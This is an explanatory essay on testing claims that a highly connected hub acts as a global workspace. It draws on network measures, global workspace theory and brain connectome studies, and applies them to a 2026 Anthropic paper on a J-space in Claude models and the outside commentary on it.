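# Is a Highly Connected Hub a Global Workspace? How to Test Claims That Infer Function from Wiring

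## What a hub is, what a global workspace is, and why the two are confused

A hub is a part of a network whose connections are unusually numerous, strong or widespread. A global workspace is a store of limited capacity whose current content is available to many specialised processes, which use it. A map of connections can show that a hub exists, because "hub" describes only wiring. Showing that a global workspace exists requires examining what other processes do with the content they receive.

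Researchers often treat hubs and global workspaces as the same thing. Neuroscientists have found densely interconnected sets of brain regions and proposed that they form the brain's global workspace. In July 2026 a team at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models, used both "global workspace" and "broadcast hub" for one set of patterns inside those models. Judging such claims requires a few terms from network science and the psychology of consciousness and, for language models, a rough idea of how they work inside.

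### Networks, modules and hubs

A network consists of nodes and the links between them, such as airports and the routes that connect them. In a map of the brain, the nodes may be single neurons or whole regions of cortex. Sporns (2014), in *Contributions and challenges for network models in cognitive neuroscience*, notes that single neurons make fairly unambiguous nodes, while researchers using whole-brain scans must first divide the cortex into regions by some anatomical or functional criterion. A region that counts as a hub under one division may be split under another into several regions, none of which is a hub.

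There is a similar choice about what counts as a link. Bressler and Menon (2010) distinguish structural brain networks, in which links are anatomical connections between neurons, from functional ones, in which two regions are linked if their recorded activity varies together. The activity of two regions can vary together without any direct fibre between them, for instance because a third region drives both. Structural connectivity describes only which parts are linked and how strongly, whether or not anything passes along the links.

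Most large networks divide into modules, which are groups of nodes with many links among themselves and few to the outside. *Annual Research Review*, a survey of how brain networks develop, compares modules to companies, whose members deal mostly with one another. The survey's simplest definition of a hub is a node with a high degree, which is the number of links it has. Among brain regions, *Rich-club in the brain's macrostructure* distinguishes provincial hubs, which have most of their links inside their own module, from connector hubs, which join modules to one another.

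*Mapping the Structural Core of Human Cerebral Cortex* (Hagmann, Cammoun and colleagues, 2008) gives a good example of a hub finding. The researchers used diffusion spectrum imaging, a type of brain scan that traces bundles of nerve fibres, to map long-distance pathways in the brains of individual living people. The resulting networks had a structural core in the posterior medial and parietal cortex, towards the back and top of the brain, and its regions were connector hubs for the major modules. The scans don't show what signals the pathways carried or whether the receiving regions used them.

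### Global workspace theory

Bernard Baars, a cognitive psychologist, published global workspace theory in 1988 as an account of consciousness. He assumed that the brain is a large collection of specialised processors working in parallel. One might recognise faces, for example, while another keeps track of where the body is. These processors need some way to share their results, so Baars proposed an information exchange. The University at Buffalo's *Baars (1988) quotes* (2009) reproduces passages in which he compares it to a classroom blackboard and a television station. Processors compete or cooperate for access to the exchange, and whichever gets in can broadcast to all the others "that can understand the message".

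Later summaries tend to omit that last qualification. In a lecture at the Collège de France, Dehaene (2026) summarizes the model as a single coalition of processors at a time sending its outputs to a capacity-limited system, which broadcasts them to all other processors. Under Baars's stricter wording, a processor that receives the signal but cannot make sense of it has not received a broadcast.

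Baars also wrote that a truly distributed system has no central executive. No single part assigns problems or gives orders, and different processors take the lead for different jobs. They exchange results in the workspace. Baars and Franklin (2003) later reduced the theory to a few assumptions. In their version, the workspace is a fleeting memory that sends its contents to many unconscious specialised networks and can integrate many competing and cooperating inputs. Neither description specifies what the workspace is made of, so it could be a region, a rhythm or a scattered set of cells.

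Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux (1998) proposed a neuronal version ten years after the book, in *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks*. They began by asking why working out 37 − 9 takes concentration, though it is computationally trivial, when seeing is computationally hard but feels effortless. They proposed that the brain has two computational spaces. One is a set of specialised processors with mostly local connections. The other is a global workspace made of neurons whose long-range axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's signals, run between distant areas of cortex. The workspace uses these axons to exchange signals with five kinds of processor, which handle perception, movement planning, long-term memory, evaluation and attention.

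In the global workspace model, no single "cardinal area" receives projections from every other area. Workspace neurons sit in many areas in varying proportions, which are especially high in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the inferior parietal cortex. These neurons send signals back down that amplify some processors and suppress others, so only some inputs enter the workspace at any moment. Only one representation can occupy the workspace at a time.

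They then built a small simulation of the Stroop task, in which a person sees a colour word printed in ink of another colour and has to name the ink. Four input units stood for words, four for ink colours and four for the spoken responses. Direct connections ran from words to responses and from colours to responses, and the word connections were stronger, because people read words more often than they name colours. Workspace units had random, patchy connections with the rest. The activity of each excitatory unit followed the rule

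$$S = \text{sigmoid}\big(S^{\text{asc}} \cdot F(S^{\text{desc}})\big)$$

where $S^{\text{asc}}$ is the ordinary input to the unit and $S^{\text{desc}}$ is the signal from higher up. The function $F$ equals 1 when the descending signal is zero, falls towards 0 when that signal is strongly negative and rises towards 2 when it is strongly positive. So the workspace can scale a processor's input from almost nothing to almost double.

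The direct connections alone were enough for the network to name a colour correctly when no word was present, though workspace activity sometimes appeared during this task. The network also read words correctly when the ink colour conflicted with them. When the task switched to naming the ink colour despite the word, the network first made a series of errors. Varying patterns of workspace activity then came and went for about 30 trials, until the network settled into a stable pattern that amplified the colour input and suppressed the word input.

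The workspace units were connected to the colour and word units throughout, but the answers to the easy tasks didn't depend on those connections. Between tasks, learning changed the strengths of some connections, but not which units were connected. So in the theory's first simulation, the same broadly connected units were sometimes idle and sometimes functioned as a workspace.

Dehaene and Lionel Naccache broadened the hypothesis from effort to conscious perception in *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness* (2001), and later work added a dynamic signature called ignition, the sudden, all-or-none entry of one content into the workspace. Dehaene and Changeux simulated ignition in *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*. With long-distance connections in place, the outcome in their model depended on how long the stimulus lasted, though the connections were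 again the same. A very brief stimulus sent a brief pulse of activity up through the levels that then died away, while one that lasted past a critical duration set off activity that reverberated for much longer.

### Why a dense core looks like a workspace

People who think of the workspace as neurons with long-range axons naturally look for it on a wiring map, where a dense core that reaches every module seems to be exactly what the theory requires. *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, which tested predictions of the theory with electrodes inside the skull, states that the active assembly of workspace neurons can distribute its contents because of its "massive interconnectivity". The statement is about an assembly that is already active and already holds some content, which is easy to miss if one remembers only "massive interconnectivity". The connections explain how the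 assembly can distribute its contents, but they do not establish that it does.

The vocabulary of network science also encourages the confusion. Sporns (2013), reviewing work on brain hubs, writes that they link communities of nodes and "ensure efficient communication and information integration". A wiring map can show that a hub links communities, but one would have to measure efficient communication separately. *Uncovering the Transcriptional Correlates of Hub Connectivity in Neural Networks* goes further and defines a node's centrality as its capacity to "influence or be influenced by other nodes by virtue of its connection topology". Under that definition, anyone who counts a node's links appears to learn something about its influence.

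In *Revisiting the global workspace orchestrating the hierarchical organization of the human brain*, Deco, Vidaurre and Kringelbach equate the workspace with a "functional rich club". A rich club is a set of hubs with more links among themselves than their numbers of links would predict. They liken the workspace to "a small core assembly of people in charge of an organization", whereas Baars's system had an exchange because nobody was in charge. A core that directs other regions and a store that other regions consult could both be hubs, but experiments on them would look quite different.

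Baars himself came to reject the idea that a single anatomical hub could be the workspace. In *Global Workspace Dynamics*, Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy (2013) reason that the cortex and thalamus contain many anatomical hubs, while a person's conscious perception at any moment is unitary and its possible contents over time are practically unlimited. They propose looking instead for a "functional hub", a changing capacity to bind signals together and propagate them, which can arise in different places at different times. Here "hub" refers to an activity and implies nothing about the number of links. They compare the broadcast to a fire alarm, which everyone hears and each person interprets according to local conditions.

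So the inference from hub to workspace can fail in both directions. A workspace might consist of neurons spread thinly over many areas, none of which stands out as a hub. The structural core that Hagmann and colleagues found, in posterior medial and parietal cortex, only partly matches the 1998 model, which gave the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex a leading place. *Annual Research Review* also reports hubs in almost all complex networks, including the internet and the chemical networks of metabolism, and few people would expect metabolism to have a global workspace. Suppose that every system with a workspace has a hub, and that nine in ten systems without a workspace have one too. Finding a hub then multiplies the odds of a workspace by 1/0.9, or about 1.1. The real proportions are unknown, but hubs are so common that finding one is, by itself, weak evidence of a workspace.

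### One wiring diagram and three different networks

Suppose a node H has equally strong links to five other nodes, and an animal appears that is either a dog or a cat. One of the five nodes names the animal, one recalls its sound, one determines whether to approach it, one stores the event in memory, and one turns the eyes towards where such an animal would go. Three quite different processes could be running on this wiring.

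- **Steady signal.** H sends the same constant signal whatever the animal is. The five nodes need this signal to run at all, much as lamps need current, and they get the identity of the animal from elsewhere.
- **One reader.** H sends a signal that differs for dogs and cats. It travels along all five links, but only the naming node responds to the difference.
- **Broadcast.** H sends the same differing signal, and all five nodes read it and use it, each for its own job.

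Here a node reads a signal if its activity depends on the signal's content, and uses the signal if what the node then does or passes on also depends on that content. The wiring diagram alone is not enough to tell which of the three networks it belongs to. Experiments can distinguish the networks, though a given experiment may not distinguish every pair.

| What the experimenter does | Steady signal | One reader | Broadcast |
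|---|---|---|---|
| Counts H's links | Five | Five | Five |
| Shows a cat instead of a dog and records H | No change in H | H changes | H changes |
| Silences H | All five nodes fail | Only naming fails | All five nodes fail |
| Shows a dog but gives H the activity it had for a cat | Nothing changes | Only the name changes | All five switch to "cat", each in its own way |

Silencing H gives the same result whether H is a power supply or a broadcaster. It measures causal influence, meaning how much other parts or the output change when someone changes this part. H has causal influence in all three networks, but it broadcasts only in the last, where the same content reaches many receivers in a form that each can use. The informative experiment leaves H running and changes its content. If the naming node then produces "cat" and the sound node produces a meow, each has used the new content for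 its own task. Mere disturbance would be unlikely to produce five different outputs that are all correct for a cat.

The 1998 simulation contains something close to this steady signal. Its vigilance signal acts on every workspace neuron, rises sharply after errors and declines slowly after correct answers. Dehaene and colleagues suppose that in the brain such signals come from the reticular neurons of the brainstem, and that some of them can switch the whole workspace between waking and deep sleep. The source of the vigilance signal has very wide connections and a large causal influence, but the signal carries neither the word nor the colour. An investigator who ranked the parts of the model by how widely they connect, or by how much damage their loss would do, could easily put the vigilance system near the top and mistake it for the workspace.

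### The parts of a transformer

Applying these distinctions to a language model requires some knowledge of the transformer, the type of network on which current language models rest. The model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Each place in the sequence is a token position. At each position the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, called the residual stream. The vector passes through a series of layers, and every layer reads it and adds something to it:

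$$h_{\text{after}} = h_{\text{before}} + (\text{what the layer adds}).$$

At the first layer, the vector holds little more than the identity of the current token. After the last layer, a fixed matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses these scores to make its prediction.

Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks do the adding. An attention head moves information between positions by taking a weighted mixture of what earlier positions hold, transforming it and adding the result at the current position. An MLP block performs a nonlinear computation on the vector at a single position. Within a single pass, content can therefore travel to later layers at the same position and, through attention, to later positions, but never to earlier layers or positions.

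Researchers find that most concepts in such a model correspond to directions in the space of possible vectors rather than to single units. The further the model's vector extends in a concept's direction, the more strongly the model represents that concept. For example, suppose the vector has two numbers instead of thousands and is (3, 1), and the direction for "spider" is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The amount of "spider" is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. If an experimenter adds twice the direction to the vector, the vector becomes (4.2, 2.6) and the amount rises to 4.6. An experimenter can also remove a concept or exchange it for another in this way, leaving the rest of the vector unchanged. This kind of intervention distinguishes the three networks around H, but it is very hard to perform in a brain.

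Every later layer of a transformer reads the residual stream by design, so the stream as a whole is a hub in every transformer, trained or untrained. The more interesting candidates are directions within the stream, and the question about wiring is whether the weights of the heads and MLP blocks respond much more to some directions than to others. A direction has no units of its own, and all directions are computed from the same numbers, so deciding what to count as a node, a difficulty Sporns described, is even harder here.

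### The J-space as a test case

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) makes a claim of this kind about Claude models, chiefly Claude Sonnet 4.5, and includes a section headed "The J-space is a broadcast hub". For each token in the vocabulary, the researchers compute a J-lens vector, the direction in the residual stream that on average most increases the model's tendency to say that token, now or later. The J-space is the set of activations that can be built from a few of these vectors with non-negative weights. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variance in the model's activity, yet in the experiments the model uses it to report what it is "thinking" of and to hold the intermediate steps of silent reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim to have found the whole architecture described by the brain theory. They have no evidence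 of sealed-off specialist modules, and the broadcast they describe runs through the layers of a single pass, without the recurrent loops of the neuronal workspace. They also take no position on subjective experience.

The section's heading combines a word about function with a word about wiring, and the two need different evidence. Much of the section analyses the model's weights to measure how strongly MLP blocks amplify J-lens vectors and how faithfully certain attention heads copy them between positions. It also reports what the model can no longer do when those heads are switched off, and experiments elsewhere in the paper replace one concept with another and track the effects across several tasks. Commentators have linked the wiring directly to global workspace theory. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, calls the dense connections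 "the kind of wiring you'd expect of a broadcasting hub". In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache write that the broad connectivity echoes the long-range architecture they had proposed for workspace neurons. Both remarks fairly describe what one would expect of a workspace. Taken alone, though, the same weights would also fit a set of directions that the MLP blocks amplify strongly but the model uses for a single purpose, such as choosing the next word.

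## State the claim so that evidence could refute it

"This network has a global workspace" is too vague to test. It could mean that some of the network's representations are available for many uses, or that the network reproduces the whole arrangement of specialised processors, competition and broadcast that Baars described. Evidence against the whole arrangement might not refute the weaker claim, so anyone who makes or judges a workspace claim has to settle how strong it is.

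### Three strengths of claim

Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the J-space paper and published their replies as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems might be conscious, distinguish three claims in their reply.

- A *privileged set* exists if certain representations are cognitively accessible, meaning roughly that the model can report them and reason flexibly with them.
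- A *privileged stream* exists if those representations also hang together, for instance because the same mechanisms govern how they enter and how they affect the rest of the model.
- A *GWT workspace* exists if the stream also has the structure that global workspace theory (GWT) describes.

Each claim implies the one above it in the list. To show how a set could fail to be a stream, Butlin and colleagues imagine a model in which some representations are accessible because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing. The two groups hardly influence each other and affect the rest of the model by different routes. The model could report all of them, but they would not share a common store. If arithmetic content competed with creative-writing content for entry, or if the same components carried both, that would be evidence for a stream.

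They consider the evidence for a privileged set in Claude strong. They see signs of a stream but aren't convinced that one exists. They don't object to Anthropic's use of "global workspace", though they think what the team found differs meaningfully from the workspace of the traditional theory.

A claim also has to specify which structure is supposed to be the workspace. "The J-space is a workspace" is a stronger claim than "something in the model is a workspace". Butlin and colleagues call this hypothetical workspace the W-space. It is unlikely to coincide with the J-space, which has one direction per vocabulary token, whereas a workspace would presumably need one representation per concept. A vocabulary may contain separate tokens for "Dog", "DOG" and "chien" but none for "sheepdog". If an experiment on the J-space fails, defenders of the claim can reasonably reply that the real workspace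 lies partly elsewhere. They have then given up the claim about the J-space, and the claim about the W-space needs its own test.

### The theory's four conditions, and what wiring can say about them

For the strongest claim, Butlin and colleagues give four conditions. The system has specialised *modules* that do sophisticated work in parallel. A limited-capacity workspace connects them, creating a *bottleneck* that requires selective attention. *Global broadcast* sends the information in the workspace to all the modules. The *selection* of what enters next depends on the workspace's current contents, which allows the workspace to coordinate the modules through a complex task.

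A wiring map can test some of these conditions much better than others. It can partly test the condition that there are modules, because it can reveal groups of nodes with dense internal links, and the absence of such groups would count against the condition. But the map doesn't show that each group specialises in a task or does anything sophisticated.

We can learn little about the bottleneck from wiring. Wiring may show that all routes between modules run through a few nodes, but those nodes might hold one item at a time or fifty. Similarly, a road map can show that all traffic crosses one bridge, but not how many cars the bridge can take.

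Wiring bears most directly on the global broadcast condition, where it is mainly useful for refuting a claim. A candidate with no route to some module cannot broadcast to it, but even when a route exists, the signals that arrive may have no effect on the module.

State-dependent selection requires at least a wired route from the workspace's current contents to whatever controls entry. Only a recording or an intervention can show that those contents affect what enters.

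Connectivity can rule out a workspace more easily than it can establish one. In a transformer, it is less useful even for ruling one out, because every later layer reads the residual stream and a test for forward routes therefore cannot fail. A wiring claim about a transformer has to compare the strength of connections to particular directions against a stated alternative.

### What Gurnee and colleagues set out to test

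Gurnee and colleagues work from a different list. They call a subset of the model's representations workspace-like if it has five functional properties:

1. *Verbal report*: the model can put the content into words when asked.
2. *Directed modulation*: an instruction can bring the content in or, less reliably, keep it out.
3. *Internal reasoning*: the content includes intermediate steps that the model uses without writing them down.
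4. *Flexible generalization*: one representation can feed many different operations.
5. *Selectivity*: routine processing mostly does without it.

They then look for three structural properties. The J-space should behave like a workspace only in a middle band of layers, which in Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs from about 38 to 92 per cent of the model's depth. It should also have limited capacity, and its directions should interact with the model's weights more broadly than other directions do.

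The two lists overlap only partly. Flexible generalization and broad interaction with the weights relate to global broadcast, and limited capacity relates to the bottleneck. The team also reports some competition for entry, which relates to selection, but leaves open whether it resembles ignition in the brain. Nothing on their list corresponds to modules. Report, modulation, reasoning and selectivity come from descriptions of what people can do with conscious thoughts, and a system could have all of them without the architecture the theory proposes to explain them.

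The team claims neither encapsulated modules nor recurrent broadcast, and broadcast is harder to define without modules. In the traditional theory, "global" means that every module receives the content. Butlin and colleagues point out that a system without clear modules presumably has many circuits that the workspace never directly affects and that aren't part of any module it does affect. "Global" then has no obvious meaning until someone lists the circuits that must receive the content. If an investigator makes that list after seeing which circuits respond, the broadcast will always count as global.

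### Rival descriptions of a well-connected part

A test can refute a workspace claim only if another description of the same part predicts a different result. The table gives five rival descriptions, including the steady signal from the earlier dog-and-cat example. "Swapping" means replacing the part's content with other content of the same kind, such as replacing "dog" with "cat".

| Description | What the part does | Observation that only this description predicts |
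|---|---|---|
| Workspace | Offers one content to many receivers, which use it | After one swap, several receivers change in the same episode, each combining the new content with information of its own |
| Relay | Passes on an answer that the sender has worked out | After a swap, receivers repeat the sender's other answer, even where their own information calls for a different one |
| Working memory only | Keeps an item until a process needs it again | A swap changes later answers once the original input has gone, and changes nothing while the input is still available |
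| Source of constant drive | Supplies a signal that receivers need in order to run | Silencing the part stops every receiver, and a steady average signal in its place restores them all |
| Switch | Sends content to one receiver at a time | A swap changes only one receiver in any episode, and which one depends on the switch's setting |
| Passive record | Registers what other parts have decided | The part's activity tracks the content, but neither swapping nor silencing it changes anything else |

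"Only" here means only among these six. One part may also play different roles in different tasks, as the workspace units did in the 1998 simulation, so anyone making the claim has to state which tasks it covers.

Anthropic considers the possibility of a passive record, which it compares to a scoreboard that follows a game without affecting it. The researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before Claude answered, "Soccer" ranked first in the J-lens readout. When they replaced the "Soccer" pattern with an equally strong "Rugby" pattern, Claude answered "rugby". Changing a passive record would not have changed the answer, so this result rules out that possibility for this task.

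The switch is harder to exclude. The team also gave Claude separate prompts about facts such as France's capital and currency, and made the same France-to-China swap in each. Claude then gave the right answers for China. Anthropic correctly argues that this counts against a separate copy of the country for each kind of question. But each prompt contained only one question, so a switch that sent the country to whichever circuit was needed would have produced the same answers. To separate the two descriptions, researchers would need to test a case in which several receivers need the country at once, or record the circuits that weren't needed for the question.

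Working memory overlaps with the workspace more than the table shows. Baars and Franklin described the workspace as a fleeting memory. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, describes the J-space in his commentary as an approximate view of a "working memory" for intermediate results, and offers no strong opinion on whether it is a global workspace. In his example, a model that reads the name "Michael Jordan" looks up basketball, Chicago and other facts before it is clear which of them the sentence will need. Since many different circuits might need "basketball" later, it is efficient to store the concept in one consistent format that they can all read. Such a memory already has many potential readers, but to be a workspace in the theory's sense, its contents would also have to compete for entry and be available to the modules simultaneously.

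Dehaene and Naccache suggested testing whether Claude needs the J-space to link items across a gap. Jack Lindsey of the Anthropic team proposed using sequences in which the first word determines the last. For example, a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river", with a variable number of distracting words in between. In preliminary results, ablating the J-space impaired completion over longer gaps but not when there was no gap. Dehaene and Naccache regard this as promising because, in their theory, bridging a delay requires conscious access. But a plain working memory would produce the same pattern, so this experiment can't distinguish between the two.

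### Hoel's objection: the search guarantees the find

Erik Hoel, a consciousness researcher, argues that the J-space claim is close to unfalsifiable. In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, an essay in his newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, he accuses the team of "strict dependency". A theory of consciousness normally uses someone's brain activity to predict whether they saw a flash, and the person's report provides a separate check. If the prediction and the report disagree, that is evidence against the theory. But if the theory equates consciousness with whatever is available for report, the prediction and the check come from the same source and can never disagree.

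Hoel thinks the J-lens builds this problem into the method, since it selects directions by their tendency to make the model say particular words. He notes that the logit lens, a simpler method that decodes an intermediate layer as if it were the last, captures much of the same structure. The team also dropped the requirements that a language model would plainly fail, such as modularity and recurrence. In his view, most of the remaining properties come naturally with reportability. "Broadcast", for example, might mean only that later layers are more likely to use highly reportable information.

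He is right about verbal report, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that some relation between the J-lens and verbalization follows from how they built it. The objection is weaker against the other properties. Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the J-space, the answer became "6". A direction that only promoted a word would have pushed the model towards saying "ant".

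The selectivity claim could also have failed. Claude can break lines of text at about the right column, which requires some record of how many characters it has written. In the J-space, the team replaced any count in the forties with one in the sixties, and the line breaks did not move. When they asked Claude for the count directly, the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65. If the line breaks had moved too, that would have been evidence against the division between flexible and automatic processing.

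These predictions can turn out wrong, and some tests of them failed in another model. Nanda and two collaborators repeated part of the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. They reproduced several results, including a weak effect of swaps on verbal report, but not the poetry or arithmetic results. Nanda suspects the cause was experimental error or the model's lesser ability.

Hoel's objection is strongest where the team chose a criterion after seeing the data. In the last few layers, the J-space mostly contains the word the model is about to produce, and the team calls these layers "motor" and excludes them from the workspace. Hoel points out that the paper itself calls this judgement "somewhat post-hoc". He also asks why other models lack the sharp division into early, middle and late blocks that the paper shows for Sonnet 4.5. An outside analysis of open models, apparently run with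 Anthropic's code, shows no such division, though Hoel cautions that it is neither his own work nor an exact replication. Nanda found four or five bands in Qwen, with blurrier edges. Gurnee and colleagues had warned that the transition is more gradual in some models and that plotting only a sample of the layers exaggerates its sharpness. Nobody had said in advance how many bands a workspace should have or how sharp they should be, so a finding of five blurry bands can count for either side.

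Fixing the criterion before measuring removes that freedom. Suppose the team had written down the following, with thresholds invented here for illustration:

> In a single forward pass of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space between 38 and 92 per cent of the model's depth broadcasts the identity of countries. Swapping one country for another there will produce the right answer for the new country on at least six of eight listed tasks, including two posed together in the same prompt. An equally large change to the country's representation outside the J-space will produce the right answer for the new country on at most two of the eight.

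Success on only five tasks would refute this statement, and so would success on six if a result outside the J-space were equally good. The statement names the system, the candidate, the receivers and the comparison, and it claims broadcast without claiming modules or a bottleneck.

A criterion fixed in advance can still be trivial. For example, "The J-space will contain reportable concepts" would be hard to refute. The criterion must therefore also concern something that the method of finding the candidate doesn't guarantee. Broad connectivity may not qualify, because the J-lens selects directions for their influence on the output. Even a well-chosen criterion wouldn't answer Hoel's complaint about theories of consciousness. It would make the claim about function refutable, but it wouldn't test the link from function to experience.

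### Tait's objection: no loop, no workspace

Izak Tait, who works on consciousness in artificial systems, accepts that the J-lens reveals something important but rejects calling it a global workspace. In *Working Memory or Global Workspace*, he argues that a global workspace needs parallel subunits that compete to submit information. The workspace selects one packet at a time and broadcasts it back to the same subunits, which process it and compete again. Each layer of a standard transformer runs only once per pass, so on his view nothing can be broadcast back to the layers. The J-space would instead be a working memory that keeps information stable while successive layers use it.

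The part of this argument about parallel processing goes too far, by the standard of Tait's own earlier work. Tait, Rode and Bensemann (2026), in *Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems*, set out six markers of a workspace in January, about six months before the J-space paper appeared. There they count a transformer's parallel attention heads as a natural basis for several producers and consumers of shared content. They rate base transformers as follows:

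| Marker | Rating for base transformers |
|---|---|
| Global availability | Partial |
| Functional concurrency (several independent producers and consumers) | Partial |
| Coordinated selection | Partial |
| Limited capacity | Weak |
| Persistence with controlled update | Absent |
| Selection and action guided by goals | Absent |

These ratings are based on the published architecture rather than on experiments inside the models, but they illustrate a criterion fixed in advance. Tait and colleagues treat the markers as jointly necessary and list look-alikes that don't count, such as a variable that feeds only one function, which is no evidence of global availability. They also require the investigator to define first what the system includes. When they include the tools and stored memory of a deployed product, Claude's rating for persistence rises from absent to partial. The claim that Claude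 has a workspace might therefore be false for a single forward pass but closer to true for the product.

There is no recurrence within a pass, and no experiment on the J-space could change that. Dehaene and Naccache also consider this a key difference from the brain, but they mention two things that may reduce its importance. Successive layers carry out serial steps, so depth could play part of the role that time plays in a brain. Each token the model produces also becomes part of its next input, which creates a loop across tokens. That loop is narrow because, although later positions can use what earlier positions computed, content from a late layer gets back to an early one only as a written token.

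The two sides disagree about what the criterion for a workspace should be, so fixing one in advance doesn't settle the dispute. If a workspace must broadcast back to the processes that supplied its content, a single forward pass is ruled out without any measurement. If it only has to make the same content available to many later processes, experiments can answer the question. Both sides can find support in the literature, because Baars describes an information exchange without specifying the machinery, while the neuronal version of the theory relies on recurrent loops. A researcher can still avoid talking past Tait by claiming "forward broadcast within one pass", since Tait could accept evidence for that and still call the J-space a working memory.

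## Measure the connections in a wiring diagram

The wiring part of any workspace claim, weak or strong, depends on a few numbers that researchers can compute from a single table. The table has one row and one column for every node. The entry $a_{ij}$ is 1 if nodes $i$ and $j$ share a link and 0 if they do not; in a weighted network, it is the strength of the link. Network scientists mainly use four measures to look for hubs, and a node can rank high on one and low on another.

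### Degree and betweenness

The simplest measure is the degree, which adds up a node's row:

$$k_i = \sum_j a_{ij}$$

If links have a direction, degree splits into in-degree, the number of links that arrive, and out-degree, the number that leave. Degree doesn't measure where the links go, so a neuron with a thousand links to neighbours that all do the same job has a higher degree than one with fifty links spread across the brain.

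Betweenness is a measure of how often a node lies on the shortest path between two others:

$$b_i = \sum_{s \neq i \neq t} \frac{\sigma_{st}(i)}{\sigma_{st}}$$

Here $\sigma_{st}$ is the number of shortest paths from node $s$ to node $t$, and $\sigma_{st}(i)$ is the number of those paths that run through $i$. If a pair of nodes has two shortest paths and one runs through $i$, that pair adds ½ to the score of $i$. A node with only two links can have high betweenness if it is the only bridge between two large groups.

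This measure assumes that signals travel by the shortest path, but a neuron has no map of the brain with which to find that path. In *Network statistics of the whole-brain connectome of Drosophila*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2024) used the first complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain to model a walker that leaves each neuron by an outgoing connection chosen at random. In the long run, the walker made 61.2 per cent of its visits to 3 per cent of the neurons. Many of these make connections in the gnathal ganglia, a region that exchanges signals with the rest of the body. Real signals don't move at random either, so any ranking of "central" neurons is only as reliable as its assumption about how signals travel.

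### The participation coefficient

The participation coefficient measures how evenly a node's links are spread over modules:

$$P_i = 1 - \sum_s \left(\frac{k_{is}}{k_i}\right)^2$$

where $k_{is}$ is the number of links from node $i$ into module $s$. Take two nodes in a network with four modules. Node A has 20 links, all inside its own module. Node B has 8 links, two into each module.

$$P_A = 1 - \left(\frac{20}{20}\right)^2 = 0 \qquad\qquad P_B = 1 - 4 \times \left(\frac{2}{8}\right)^2 = 0.75$$

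A is a much bigger hub than B by degree. B has the highest participation coefficient possible in this network, which is $1 - 1/M$ for $M$ modules. Someone looking for a workspace would probably start with B, since A links directly only to nodes in its own module. But B's eight links may be too weak for anything to depend on them.

The participation coefficient doesn't measure how many links a node has. A node with one link into each of two modules scores 0.5, and so does a node with fifty links into each. Researchers therefore usually select high-degree nodes first and then sort them by participation. *Polarity-specific high-level information propagation in neural networks* uses a common set of cut-offs, in which hubs are provincial up to 0.30, connector up to 0.75 and "kinless" above that. No node in a network with four modules can be kinless, because the coefficient can't exceed 0.75 in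 such a network.

The score also depends on where someone draws the module boundaries. If another algorithm merged the four modules into two, B's coefficient would fall from 0.75 to 0.5, though none of its links had changed.

### The rich-club coefficient

The rich-club coefficient describes a set of nodes. Choose a degree $k$, discard every node with $k$ or fewer links, and compare the number of links among the remaining nodes with the number there could be:

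$$\phi(k) = \frac{2E_{>k}}{N_{>k}(N_{>k}-1)}$$

$N_{>k}$ is the number of nodes that remain and $E_{>k}$ is the number of links among them. A value of 1 means that every node has a link to every other remaining node.

Nodes with many links are likely to have links to one another by chance, so $\phi$ tends to rise with $k$ even in a random network. To correct for this, researchers shuffle the links while preserving every node's degree. They take two links, say A–B and C–D, swap their ends to make A–D and C–B, and repeat this many times. The normalised coefficient is

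$$\phi_{\text{norm}}(k) = \frac{\phi(k)}{\phi_{\text{random}}(k)}$$

Suppose 12 nodes remain, with 66 possible links among them. If 50 of those links exist, and the shuffled networks have an average of 40 links among the same nodes, the normalised coefficient is 50/40 = 1.25. Values above 1 over a range of $k$ indicate a rich club. The coefficient counts only links inside the club, so it doesn't measure how well the members connect to the rest of the network, which matters more for a workspace.

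### The human rich club

In *Rich-Club Organization of the Human Connectome*, van den Heuvel and Sporns (2011) looked for a rich club in 21 healthy adults. They used diffusion tensor imaging, which measures the direction in which water diffuses most easily at each point. Water moves more easily along nerve fibres than across them, so a program can use these directions to trace the likely course of a fibre bundle. They divided each brain into 82 regions, 68 of them in the cortex, and counted two regions as linked if a traced line touched both. For the group network, they kept only the links that appeared in at least 75 per cent of participants.

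Compared with 1,000 shuffled networks, the group network had a rich club for values of $k$ from 11 to 17 (p = 0.028). Weighting each link by its number of traced lines strengthened the evidence (p < 0.001). At $k$ = 17 the club had twelve members, six on each side of the brain: the superior frontal cortex, the superior parietal cortex, the precuneus (on the inner surface towards the back), the hippocampus, the thalamus and the putamen. Almost every other region had a direct link to at least one of them.

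The participation coefficient classed the three cortical regions as connector hubs on both sides, and the thalamus and putamen as provincial despite their high degree. This result depends on the modules, which in this network were the left front, right front, left back and right back of the brain. A connector hub here is a region whose links cross between these quarters, which doesn't show that it joins, say, vision to memory. The result also depends on the cut-off, which was 0.5 instead of 0.30. A region that divided its links equally between two quarters would count as provincial here but as a connector with the 0.30 cut-off.

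Van den Heuvel and Sporns also found that 89 per cent of the shortest paths between regions outside the club passed through at least one member. The average for randomly chosen sets of regions was 32 per cent, but these sets matched the club only in size. Any set of regions with many links will lie on many short paths, so the members' number of links may explain much of the difference.

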